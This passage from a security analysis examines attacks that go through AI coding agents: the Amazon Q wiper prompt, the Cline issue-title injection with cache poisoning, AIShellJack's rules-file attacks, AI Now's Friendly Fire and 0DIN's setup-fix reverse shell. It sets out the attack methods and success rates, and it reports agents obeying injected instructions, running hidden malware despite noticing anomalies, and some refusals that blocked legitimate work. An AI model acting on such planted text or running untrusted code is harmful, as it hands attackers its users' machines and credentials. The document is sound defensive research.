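A month before the Nx attack, an intruder made a similar choice with Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with more access than it needed. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

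The added code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line tool in a mode that skips approval. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the prompt contained instructions for the model to return the computer to a nearly new state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from working and that it had not changed any customer's systems. AWS withdrew the version and released a clean one.

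Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to trace the intruder's steps. In one file, he replaced a harmless operating-system command with one that ran Amazon Q. He then changed the packaging script to add this file to the extension only when Amazon built a version for release, which kept the change out of tests. Amazon released the extension four days later.

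The line he replaced could already run an operating-system command, so he could have written a command that deleted files directly. Instead, he wrote one that started a model and told it to delete them, which added at least two ways to fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) describes the target as the separate Q command-line tool, so the user would have needed that tool installed. The model would also have had to follow the instruction, and this incident doesn't show whether it would have, because the call never succeeded.

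The intruder may not have wanted the attack to work. He told 404 Media that he could have done far more damage and wanted to expose Amazon's "AI" security as theatre. SC Media quotes him describing the code as a wiper "designed to be defective". The syntax error fits this account, but someone who had made a mistake might say the same. If he was telling the truth, the prompt was useful to him as publicity, because a coding assistant told to wipe its users' computers attracts more attention than a deletion command.

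Parts of his story remain unconfirmed. He said he received administrator access after submitting a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity from his account in the repository that month. AWS's explanation of the token does not depend on that detail.

### Attackers who tried again in 2026

Attackers tried again despite the disappointing results. In early 2026, someone published a tampered version of the VS Code extension for Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, on the Open VSX marketplace. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026) describes code that used coding agents on the victim's machine to collect sensitive information and send it out. Pillar Security lists five agents that the extension tried to start, including Claude, Codex and Gemini.

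The attacker described in GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) delegated more to agents than the Nx attacker had, using a prompt that asked them both to gather the information and to publish it in a GitHub repository. Putting less of the theft in fixed code gives a scanner less to find, but the attacker loses more if the model refuses. The Nx script still stole thousands of credentials when its agents did nothing, because it collected the most valuable ones without them.

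Newer models can still refuse attackers' instructions. Pillar Security reports that, in the same campaign, the attacker replaced the instruction file of a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests. Claude Code recognised the new instructions as hostile and refused them within 82 seconds. Pillar Security calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack while it was under way. This single case doesn't show how often such attacks fail.

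Malware that GitGuardian analysed in April 2026 looked for six coding agents, sent each one a short greeting and selected the first to reply. This avoids the missing logins and exhausted accounts that had caused many of the calls in the Nx attack to fail. However, a model that answers a greeting may still refuse to search for somebody's keys.

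## From an issue title to 4,000 installations: the Cline compromise

In the Nx and Amazon Q attacks, the attacker's code had to reach a victim's machine before it could call a model. In early 2026, somebody attacking Cline, an open-source coding agent, apparently used a model to get his code running. He opened a GitHub issue with a title meant to steer an agent the project used, which probably gave him access to the project's npm publishing token. Three weeks later, somebody used that token to publish a tampered release of Cline, whose install script added another agent, OpenClaw, to users' machines.

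An embedded shell could have done everything the tampered release did and much more, but it could not have replaced the agent in the break-in, because nobody at Cline would have run the attacker's script.

### An agent with a shell for every new issue

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Claude Code whenever a new GitHub issue arrived, to help sort them. Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the workflow put the issue's title into Claude's prompt and gave Claude tools for running shell commands and editing files. The maintainers had also chosen a setting that let any GitHub user trigger it. Claude ran on a temporary machine provided by GitHub, with nobody to approve its commands.

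Khan wrote issue titles claiming that Claude had to install a helper package before it could continue. The package's address appeared to point to Cline's own repository but led to a stranger's copy containing a hostile install script. When Claude installed the package, npm ran the script before Claude had a chance to read it. The harmful code was therefore an embedded shell here too, and the model's role was to install it.

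### From the issue to the publishing token

The job that sorted issues had access to few secrets. Cline kept its publishing tokens in a separate job, which released a test version every night. But the two jobs shared a cache, where workflows store downloaded packages for reuse.

A job could not overwrite packages already in the cache, but since November 2025 GitHub had deleted the least recently used ones as soon as a cache grew beyond 10 GB. An attacker running code in the first job could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine packages, and store tampered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load the attacker's code and expose its tokens, which could publish Cline's ordinary releases as well as its test versions.

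Once the first script was running, none of this required a model. Khan had already used the same technique on a repository belonging to Angular, Google's web framework. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (2026), he describes getting in through a branch name that a workflow inserted into a shell script. He then poisoned the cache and stole a bot account's access token. Google paid him $31,337 for the report.

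Khan did not carry out the whole attack on Cline. The public evidence for each step is as follows:

| Step | What Khan demonstrated | What happened at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent install a package | Worked in every test on a copy of the repository | Somebody opened an issue with a similar title on 28 January |
| Poison the cache | Worked on Angular's repository | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of cache poisoning |
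| Steal a credential | Took a bot's token from Angular | Somebody had a working npm token by 17 February |
| Publish a release | Not attempted | Somebody published Cline 2.3.0 on 17 February |

Much of the evidence about the attacker comes from Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The account that opened the issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's automation service. The account closed the issue about five minutes after opening it and changed the title to "user error". The original title followed the ones in Khan's test repository, which Khan had left public, so the attacker seems to have copied the method 12 days before Khan published it.

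Bargury attributes the compromise to this account with high confidence. But the public evidence does not include a log of Claude following the instruction in the issue title, and the attacker deleted the script that the package would have downloaded. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan could not tell whether the cache poisoning began with the issue, although he called that the most obvious path. It is also the most likely explanation, because the failures began three days after the issue and the nightly job held the token that somebody later used.

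Cline had plenty of time to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times before publishing his account on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But Rizwan (2026) admits in Cline's *Post-mortem* that the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. That mistake had nothing to do with AI, and without it the stolen token would have been useless by 17 February.

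### What the stranger gained

If no agent had been reading the issues, the attacker's install script would have stayed in his own copy of Cline's repository, because nobody at Cline had any reason to install it. A maintainer might have followed the instruction in the issue title, but could also have ignored it, since asking for an unknown package is an odd request.

The sceptical argument therefore does not seem to cover this attacker. He could not publish Cline's packages or change its code, but he could write text for an agent with shell access. By Chen's test, this would be a real security flaw.

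Cline's maintainers made the relevant decision about trust in December, when they connected the agent to every future issue without knowing what a stranger would write in January. Rizwan says that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This slightly overstates the danger, because a model may refuse malicious instructions, but maintainers would be wise to plan as if it were true.

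### A release that needed no agent

The person who published Cline 2.3.0 added an install script to the file that describes the package and left everything else, including Cline's program, unchanged, according to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). The script downloaded the latest version of OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. The release was available for about eight hours.

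The figure of 4,000 comes from StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm. Likhith (2026) counts approximately 4,000 downloads in the company's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Grith describes these downloads as machines in its headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The number of developers' machines may be lower, since automated build systems also download packages and one machine can download a package more than once.

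This half of the attack is a conventional case of a malicious author using an install script. The attacker had gained publishing access and could have had the script steal credentials, as the Nx attacker did. Instead, the script installed an agent, an odd choice that LWN readers discussed at length when the site linked to Grith's article in March 2026.

One reader asked why anyone with a working install script would use it to install OpenClaw rather than a remote-access program. The reader also pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it credentials for a model. If the attacker had supplied credentials, investigators might have used them to identify him. Users who had already set up OpenClaw with their own credentials had installed it before the attack, so the script gave the attacker little on their machines.

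Likhith takes the danger more seriously. He argues that OpenClaw installs a background service that survives restarts, accepts commands and can reach the user's secrets. But The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, as saying that the installation did not set up or start this service. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but it matters little here because the script fetched the latest version. Even if he is right about the danger, a conventional remote-access program would have served an attacker at least as well, as the LWN reader observed.

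That reader could think of only one purpose, inflating OpenClaw's installation figures. Others suggested that the attacker wanted a joke or a news story about one AI installing another. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The harmless payload fits several of these explanations, so the motive can't be determined from it.

It may also explain a disagreement over severity. The official advisory rates the incident as low, while Bargury considers it as serious as such incidents can be. The low rating is reasonable for what the release did to its users, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver credential-stealing code to all of them.

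StepSecurity's conventional monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after publication because a user account had published it, whereas an automated job had published Cline's earlier releases with a signed record of their origin. This check did not require analysing OpenClaw or detecting a hostile prompt.

### Titles were dangerous before agents

A sceptic can object that strangers were breaking into build workflows through titles long before agents read them. The Nx attack began with a pull-request title that a workflow passed to a shell. The account that attacked Cline had used a branch name the same way a day earlier, against the software company New Relic's test repository.

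GitHub's researchers had described this flaw, called script injection, years before. Lobacevski (2021), in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, gives the example of a workflow that checks whether an issue title has the right form. Before the shell starts, GitHub copies the title into the text of the script. If the title contains a quotation mark followed by a command, the shell treats the quotation mark as the end of the title and runs the command.

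The fix takes a couple of lines. The workflow stores the title in an environment variable, and the script refers to the variable by name, inside quotation marks. The shell parses the script before it inserts the title, so it treats the whole title as data. GitHub repeated this advice in *How to secure GitHub Actions workflows* (2023). A project that follows it can still receive a malicious title, but the shell will not run the title as a command in that script.

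The objection is therefore right that agents did not create the opportunity to attack a project through an issue title. In both cases, a stranger's text makes a privileged job do something its owner did not intend, and the attacker can then use the same cache trick. The older flaw is also more useful to an attacker where it exists, because a shell runs a well-formed command every time, while an agent may refuse.

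But Cline's workflow had avoided the older flaw. According to the settings Khan published, it passed the title to Claude Code as an input instead of writing it into a shell script. Lobacevski gives this arrangement as an example that is safe from script injection. A reviewer applying his rule in 2021 would have found nothing wrong with how the workflow handled the title, because the danger came from what Claude Code did after receiving it.

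### Why quoting does not protect a model

Quoting works because a shell has fixed rules about which characters can start or end a command, but a language model has no such rules. Even if a workflow puts the title in quotation marks, labels it as untrusted or stores it in a variable first, the model still has to read the title to sort the issue, and the words can still influence its next action.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He explains that programmers can send a database its command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A model has no such separation, so he concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind. He calls a model an "inherently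 confusable deputy".

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, distinguish script injection from attacks on agents by what the attacker must control. Script injection requires text that fits the shell's grammar, while an attack on an agent requires only text whose meaning influences the agent. One of their examples, adapted from a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, shows both kinds of control. An agent reads an issue and chooses labels for it, and a script then applies them. Quoting a label prevents the shell from running it as a command, but does not prevent the issue's text from manipulating the agent's choice of label.

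The same difference affects detection. A program can search workflow files for places where GitHub copies a title into a script, and Lobacevski's team published such a tool. Searching titles and comments for hostile instructions is much harder, because an attacker can word them in countless ways. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After filtering, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of them were false alarms, including ordinary English and discussions of prompt injection.

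Some workflows still expose an agent to strangers. Wang and colleagues built a tool that traces untrusted text into agents' prompts, and ran it on 13,392 workflows. It reported 519 potential flaws, of which they confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker. These flaws aren't evidence of actual break-ins, but they suggest that Cline's mistake was not unusual. The tool can find how the text reaches an agent but can't make the text safe, so the project must decide whether the agent should read it or what the agent may do afterwards.

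### How often the model obeys

One could argue that a model good enough at refusing would make quoting unnecessary, and some of the evidence is encouraging. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks in real GitHub workflows instead of simulating them. Three Claude models resisted all four attacks placed in the text of issues and pull requests, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks tried on them. Both attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4o mini.

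Khan, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 4.5 complied in all his tests. Isbarov and colleagues did not test that model. Their attacks also included requests to reveal credentials, which may be easier for a model to detect than a request to install a helper. They ran each attack only five times and point out that five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 43%. An attacker on GitHub can retry by opening another issue, and the account that attacked Cline opened several.

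Whether a model resists an attack also depends on how the attack reaches it. When a pull request added an instruction file containing two attacks to the project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 followed both, although they had resisted the same attacks in ordinary text. The agent program had loaded the stranger's file as guidance from the project's owner. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks even in the instruction file, so newer models may be improving on this kind of attack too.

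Actual attacks seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo looked for instructions hidden from human readers in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. When they replayed these against five models, the attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19% of cases. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the text stopped the attacks entirely. But Cline's attacker wrote his instructions in a visible issue title, so that defence would not have helped Cline, and the study would not have counted his issue.

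### Taking away the shell

Even if nobody can make the text safe, a project can limit the damage. One LWN reader compared the problem with web pages, where a site can either neutralise what visitors type or stop the browser from running scripts in it. The reader thought that the first approach would not work with language models and that few companies want the second, because agents are valuable for what they can do unsupervised.

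Cline did not need to make that sacrifice, because an agent can sort issues without a shell. Khan recommended restricting it to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Cline now says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. It has also stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, which would block the later part of the attack however it began.

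Such limits can miss attacks and interfere with ordinary work. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, restricting the agent's tools reduced successful attacks from nine to five, but the agent could then complete only four of five ordinary review tasks. Four of the five attacks that still worked persuaded the agent to overlook bad code, which it can do without a shell. Ignoring contributions from outsiders stopped all nine attacks, but outsiders then received no automatic review.

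David C passes on a rule from Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger on GitHub may open an issue but may not run commands on Cline's build machines, so an agent reading the issue should not be able to run them either. The rule is much harder to follow on a developer's own computer, where an agent needs a shell to build and test a project that strangers may have written.

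## Instructions hidden in a cloned project: AIShellJack and the AI Now test

When a developer clones a stranger's repository and opens it with a coding agent, the agent may read an instruction file that came with the code. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often agents carry out attacks planted in such files. The agents ran the attackers' commands in 41% to 84% of tests, depending on the tool, the model and the project.

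Coding agents create a new risk for developers who only want to find out whether a project is safe. In a 2026 test by the AI Now Institute, agents that were supposed to check a library for security problems ran a hostile program hidden in it. Sceptics are right that developers who build the project face this kind of risk even without an agent, since anyone who can add an instruction file to a repository can also add a hostile build script.

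### 314 attacks in five projects

Liu and colleagues wrote a program called AIShellJack to run their tests. They planted the attacks in rules files, which are instruction files that set out coding conventions and that developers share online. The researchers took five from a popular public collection and paired each with a real open-source project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. The projects included a TypeScript search tool, a C++ program and a browser extension.

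The attacks came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. Companies can test their security software with Atomic Red Team, a free library of commands that imitate those techniques. The researchers adapted 314 of these commands for Linux, covering 70 techniques. Some commands search for passwords or record keystrokes, while others create a user account or schedule a program to run later.

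Most of the planted instructions contained no command, so the agent had to work it out itself. The researchers described each task in plain English and removed words such as "steal" and "adversary", which might have led a model to refuse. They gave every description the same introduction, which presented the task as a required first step for debugging.

For each test, AIShellJack opened a project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules file. It gave the agent up to three minutes and recorded the commands the agent ran. The researchers had set both tools to skip approvals, which they argue developers often do. The results therefore show what an agent will try, but not how often a developer would allow it.

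### How the researchers judged success

An agent rarely reproduces a command word for word, so AIShellJack compared the agent's commands with the original piece by piece and accepted common substitutes. It counted an attack as successful if at least 20% of the pieces matched, or if any matching piece did more than routine preparation such as creating a folder.

This is a low bar, because agents routinely search and list files. But two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that AIShellJack had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. The rest were incomplete for reasons such as a missing file or the time limit. If the 89.6% share was the same throughout, the agents completed between about 37% and 75% of the attacks.

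The researchers compared tools and models on the TypeScript project:

| Tool | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The tool mattered more than the model. Claude's rate was 17 percentage points lower in Copilot than in Cursor, and Gemini's was 36 points lower. Gemini's rate was higher than Claude's in Cursor but lower in Copilot, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

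Success also depended on the attack's purpose. When Cursor chose the model, attacks that gathered information about the machine succeeded in 91% of tests across the five projects. The rate was 77% for collecting data, 68% for obtaining credentials, 63% for keeping access to the machine and 56% for sending data out. This order makes sense, since a developer might ask an agent to list a machine's settings but would rarely ask it to send files to an unknown server. The 56% figure is less certain than the others because only nine of the attacks were designed to send data out.

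Blocking the agent's terminal might not have helped. In another 314 tests, the researchers told Cursor to write the commands into a program file and then run it. In 277 of them, Cursor wrote files with code that matched the attack. If Cursor could not run such a file, the developer might run it later.

### The wording of the attack

The researchers repeated 20 of the data-collection attacks with different wording. When they changed the developer's request, between 15 and 19 of the attacks still succeeded, even if the developer asked for something unrelated and did not mention the rules file. At most one succeeded when the attacker's introduction lacked the heading that made the task compulsory.

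The high rates therefore apply to a wording that worked, not to hostile instructions in general. This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker can try many versions on his own machine before publishing one. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes a program that automates this search. The paper reports high success rates and finds that existing detectors do not reliably recognise the resulting files.

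The figures are also old, because Liu and colleagues tested the tools and models of mid-2025. Newer models seem harder to mislead. Four of the five models in the replay by Nakibly and Babo resisted the attacks. Some of their refusals also blocked the legitimate task, in a few cases even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. But those attacks were not in instruction files, which an agent may obey more readily.

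### Does an agent adapt where a script fails?

Liu and colleagues' second claim matters more to the dispute than the success rates. In one test, the planted text included a request for stored credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Cursor searched the whole disk for folders with the name AWS's tools use, then searched only the home folders, and finally listed the contents of its own user's AWS folder.

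Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generalize from this example in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They argue that traditional malware may stop in an unexpected environment, whereas an agent will work out what went wrong and keep trying until it achieves the attacker's goal.

The example does not show this, because Cursor met no obstacle that would have stopped a script. Cursor began with a slow search and switched to a faster one, and the folder was in its usual place. A script that looked there first would have finished in one step, and it could also have included a list of other places to try.

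Why Cursor changed its search is unclear, because the researchers recorded its commands but not its reasoning. In 2025 they wrote that the agent "seems" to have recognised the inefficiency, but they stated this as fact in the 2026 article.

The other agents were less persistent. Only three of the five combinations of tool and model carried out the search. One of these, Cursor with Claude, looked only in the current folder, where AWS credentials would not normally be.

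The experiment was also poorly suited to testing the claim. The researchers ran it on one kind of machine, a Linux server rented from Google, so the agents had no unfamiliar systems to adapt to. Each attack had started as a fixed command, so the researchers had a script for every task, but they did not compare the scripts' results with the agents'. A fairer test would run both scripts and agents on machines with missing programs and files in unusual places.

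AIShellJack does show that an agent can save an attacker some work. He can describe a goal in a sentence and leave the commands to the model, but he can't predict what the model will do. One attack told agents to overwrite the machine's list of authorized login keys with the list's existing contents. Cursor did so directly when it chose its own model, three other combinations of editor and model made a temporary copy first, and Copilot with Gemini ignored the instruction.

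The Nx attack showed the same mix of benefits and drawbacks. Neither it nor AIShellJack tested tasks that need judgement, where adaptability is probably most useful.

### The hostile build script

Sceptics can accept all of AIShellJack's results and still deny that the agent gives the attacker anything new. Whoever controls a repository controls its Makefile and install scripts as well as its rules file. A build script runs whenever the developer builds the project, without depending on a model to follow the attacker's instructions.

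Attackers seem to find conventional code useful. Liu and colleagues cite the security company Snyk's scan of 3,984 agent skills, which are packaged instructions that developers add to their agents. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with traditional malware.

A repository can attack an agent's user without deceiving the model. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes flaws that the company Manifold Security found in seven coding agents. Git can run a helper command named in a project's settings. The agents ran Git as they started, so just opening a project that had arrived as a zip file or shared folder could run the attacker's command. A developer who typed an ordinary Git command in the same folder would have run it too.

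But the sceptics' reply does not cover the attack that Liu and colleagues assumed, in which the attacker could change only a shared rules file that the developer then copied into their own project. Such a file comes with no build script. An instruction file can also reach an agent outside any project, as Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports.

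For a cloned repository, the reply is much stronger, but a build script becomes less reliable when an agent does the building. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put ordinary malicious code into the build and test files of 20 real projects. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks and let it run commands without approval. They counted an attack as successful if a secret planted on the machine reached their test server. The results, from 1,920 runs, were:

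| Task given to the agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent sometimes recognised the malicious code. In one project, it noticed a suspicious install script during setup and warned the user before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it ran a malicious test file without comment. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats build files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. Adding security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warnings came too late.

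Whether malicious code runs thus depends on the developer's task, since an agent fixing a bug may never run the file that contains it. The effect of the text in AIShellJack's rules files depended less on the task because the agent found and read those files whatever it was asked to do. The two studies used different models, so their percentages aren't comparable. Together, though, they suggest why an attacker who controls a whole repository might plant both code and text.

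### Friendly Fire

All four of Zhu and colleagues' tasks gave the agent some reason to run the project's code. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, tested agents on a task closer to just inspecting the code. They called their demonstration Friendly Fire because it attacked people using agents for defence.

The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. A note in the README recommended running a security script before submitting changes. The script appeared to run well-known code checkers, but it also started a hostile program disguised as the compiled version of a harmless source file beside it. Nothing in geopy's own code used the script or the program, so a developer could have used the library normally without starting either.

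They then asked each agent to run security tests on the folder. They used Claude Code in "auto-mode" and Codex in "auto-review". In both settings, a classifier (another AI model) approves commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to the user. Anthropic and OpenAI present these settings as safer than skipping approval entirely. The Hacker News (2026) points out that both are optional, so the attack works only if the user has turned one on.

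The agents read the README, inspected the script and the program, decided that both were safe, and ran them without asking the user for approval. The researchers had designed the attack only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some of the newer models noticed a problem but ran the program anyway. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files were not part of the published version of geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code. Running the program after noticing a problem is more worrying than failing to notice one, because a careful human reviewer would probably have stopped after either discovery.

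The disguise did matter. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, had earlier added an instruction telling agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected and refused the instruction, but some other agents did not. Friendly Fire's README contained only advice of a kind that many real projects give, with no such obvious order.

### Limits of the demonstration

Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate and report results for only one library. The attack stopped once the hostile program had started. In the tested setup, the program ran directly on the host machine instead of in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. The Hacker News found no reports of anyone using the method in a real attack. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had responded when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up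 cybersecurity could be turned against you*.

The wording of the request is another weakness. The researchers describe the task as a review, but "security testing" can reasonably include running a project's own checks. An agent asked only to read the files might have behaved differently. In NVIDIA's earlier test, Cursor installed a hostile package after a request to review pull requests, which suggests that the word "testing" isn't essential. But neither experiment shows how often an agent runs code when the user has explicitly asked it not to.

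### The reviewer who never meant to run the code

The sceptics' reply succeeds only if the attacker can plant a build script and the victim runs it. A person who has downloaded a stranger's library to decide whether it is safe to run may not intend to run the script. Until he builds, tests or uses the library, a hostile build script normally does not execute.

The difference becomes clearer when the victims are separated by what they do with the project:

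| What the developer does | Hostile build script | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the project himself | Runs | Adds little |
| Asks an agent to set the project up | Runs unless the agent notices it | May lead the agent to run something else |
| Reads the files himself | Normally does not run | Works only if it persuades him |
| Asks an agent to review the files | Runs only if the agent starts it | May lead the agent to start it |
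| Copies only a rules file | Is not there | May lead the agent to run commands |

The sceptics' argument is convincing when a developer builds the project, and nearly as convincing when a developer asks an agent to follow its setup steps, because in both cases the developer has decided to run a stranger's code. The reviewer has not decided to run it. By Chen's test, the attacker in Friendly Fire does gain something, because he starts with inert files on the reviewer's disk and ends with a program running under the reviewer's account.

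The attacker still uses ordinary malicious code, as in the attack on Cline, and the README only triggers it. But by the sceptics' own reasoning, developers have good reason to inspect strangers' code before running it, and an agent that runs the code during the inspection defeats the purpose.

Some human reviewers would also follow the README's advice, even though that means trusting a suspicious project's author to supply the test. The experiment shows that a reviewer who would never have run the script himself can now be attacked through his agent. Milanov and Khlaaf did not test people, so their results can't establish whether agents are easier to mislead.

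If the same README is harmless to a reviewer without an agent but dangerous to one whose agent can run commands, the agent has given attackers another way in. Sceptics could fairly blame the reviewer for letting an agent run commands on untrusted files, but in doing so they concede that the agent added the risk.

### How far the conclusion reaches

In its policy summary, the AI Now Institute goes well beyond the reviewer's case and advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems. It argues that better models cannot solve the problem. It also doubts that human approval would help much, because people tire of checking commands and come to rely on the machine's judgement.

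Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that a model update won't remove the weakness, but rejects the suggestion that this makes agents unsuitable for defensive work. He attributes the danger to giving one agent untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to a sensitive environment, with only a classifier to protect the user.

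Mahammadli's narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Friendly Fire tested agents that had all of these things at once. An agent that could only read files could not have started the program, and a sandbox might have contained it. The AI Now researchers reply that sandboxes also have flaws, including recent ones in Claude Code's sandbox, but they did not try to escape from one.

Taking away the shell would also limit what the reviewer can learn, because some problems appear only when a program runs. An agent without a shell can still overlook bad code, as in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, and the developer may then run the hostile library himself.

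## An agent that repairs a failed setup: Mozilla 0DIN's clean repository

In June 2026, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, published a demonstration in which Claude Code set up a repository with no visible malware, ran into an error and applied the recommended fix, which gave an attacker control of the machine. A developer who asks an agent to get a stranger's project running has already decided to run the stranger's code, but the demonstration seems to suggest that the agent still adds more than a little danger.

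The same fix would also have compromised a person who followed the project's instructions. The agent removed a chance for that person to stop and check, though people seem to check less often than one would hope.

### How the fix opened a shell

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes an attack with three parts. Ordinary setup notes tell the user to install the project's requirements and then run an initialisation command. A Python package does not work until the user runs that command, and its error message recommends doing so. The command starts a setup script, which looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. The script appears to fetch a setting, but it runs whatever text comes back as a command.

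The developer in the demonstration asked Claude Code only to get the project running. Claude Code installed the requirements, tried to use the package, read the error and ran the recommended command. The DNS record held an encoded command that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine through which an attacker can run commands with the developer's permissions. The terminal showed only messages that the platform was initialising and that the environment was ready.

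Hall and Engelbrecht do not say which Claude model they used, how many times they tried the attack or which approval setting was on. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, and they call the fix a "pre-authorised setup step". This could mean that Claude Code was skipping approvals, that the developer had already allowed such commands, or that the developer approved one that looked innocent. Their account shows that the attack can work but not how often it does, and they report no real victims.

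### Code that was already running

Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats the claim. This is true only of the final command, since the setup script contained the line that fetched and ran it. They themselves call that line "the whole trick".

A script that runs whatever a stranger's server returns is dangerous even if the server currently returns nothing harmful. A reviewer who opened the script could see the danger, and a scanner could search for the pattern. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in saying that no scanner would ever catch the attack. But neither a reviewer nor a scanner could tell from the repository what the fetched command would do, and the attacker could change the command at any time by editing the DNS record.

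Like a malicious install script, the setup script ran its author's commands on the user's machine. It fetched the harmful command instead of containing it, but malicious authors were doing that long before coding agents existed. The attacker had little need for the agent. The error message came from his own Python package, so the package was already running with the developer's permissions and could have opened the connection itself. Having the agent fix the error made the attack look more innocent but gave the attacker no new access.

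The attack did not depend on an agent's willingness to fix errors either. The setup notes told users to run the initialisation command before any other, so a person who followed them in order would have opened the shell without seeing the error. By Chen's test, the attacker gained no more from the agent than he would have from a person who followed the notes.

### The moment before pressing Enter

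A more cautious human might have checked the command before running it. Package managers don't check whether a package's name and source are the ones the developer intended. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) argue in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that this risk has long been tolerable because a developer who types the command pauses briefly before pressing Enter, and may notice a misspelt name or an unfamiliar address. An agent that runs commands without approval removes this pause.

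The command in 0DIN's case looked harmless, so the developer would have had to open the script behind it to find the problem. An agent can read a short script in seconds, but it may run it without reading it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models, operating a desktop computer, received a README with instructions to run a setup script. Neither model opened the script first in any trial. The agents in Friendly Fire inspected the files before running them, but their users had asked for a security test.

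Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. This would restore the pause in a more useful form, if the user reads what the agent shows. An attacker could still get around it by returning harmless text when the agent first looks up the record and a hostile command when the script runs.

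### How often people stop

Ideally, researchers would give the same hostile project to developers working by hand and developers using agents, and count how many in each group noticed the problem. The available studies do not do this, but they provide some indirect evidence.

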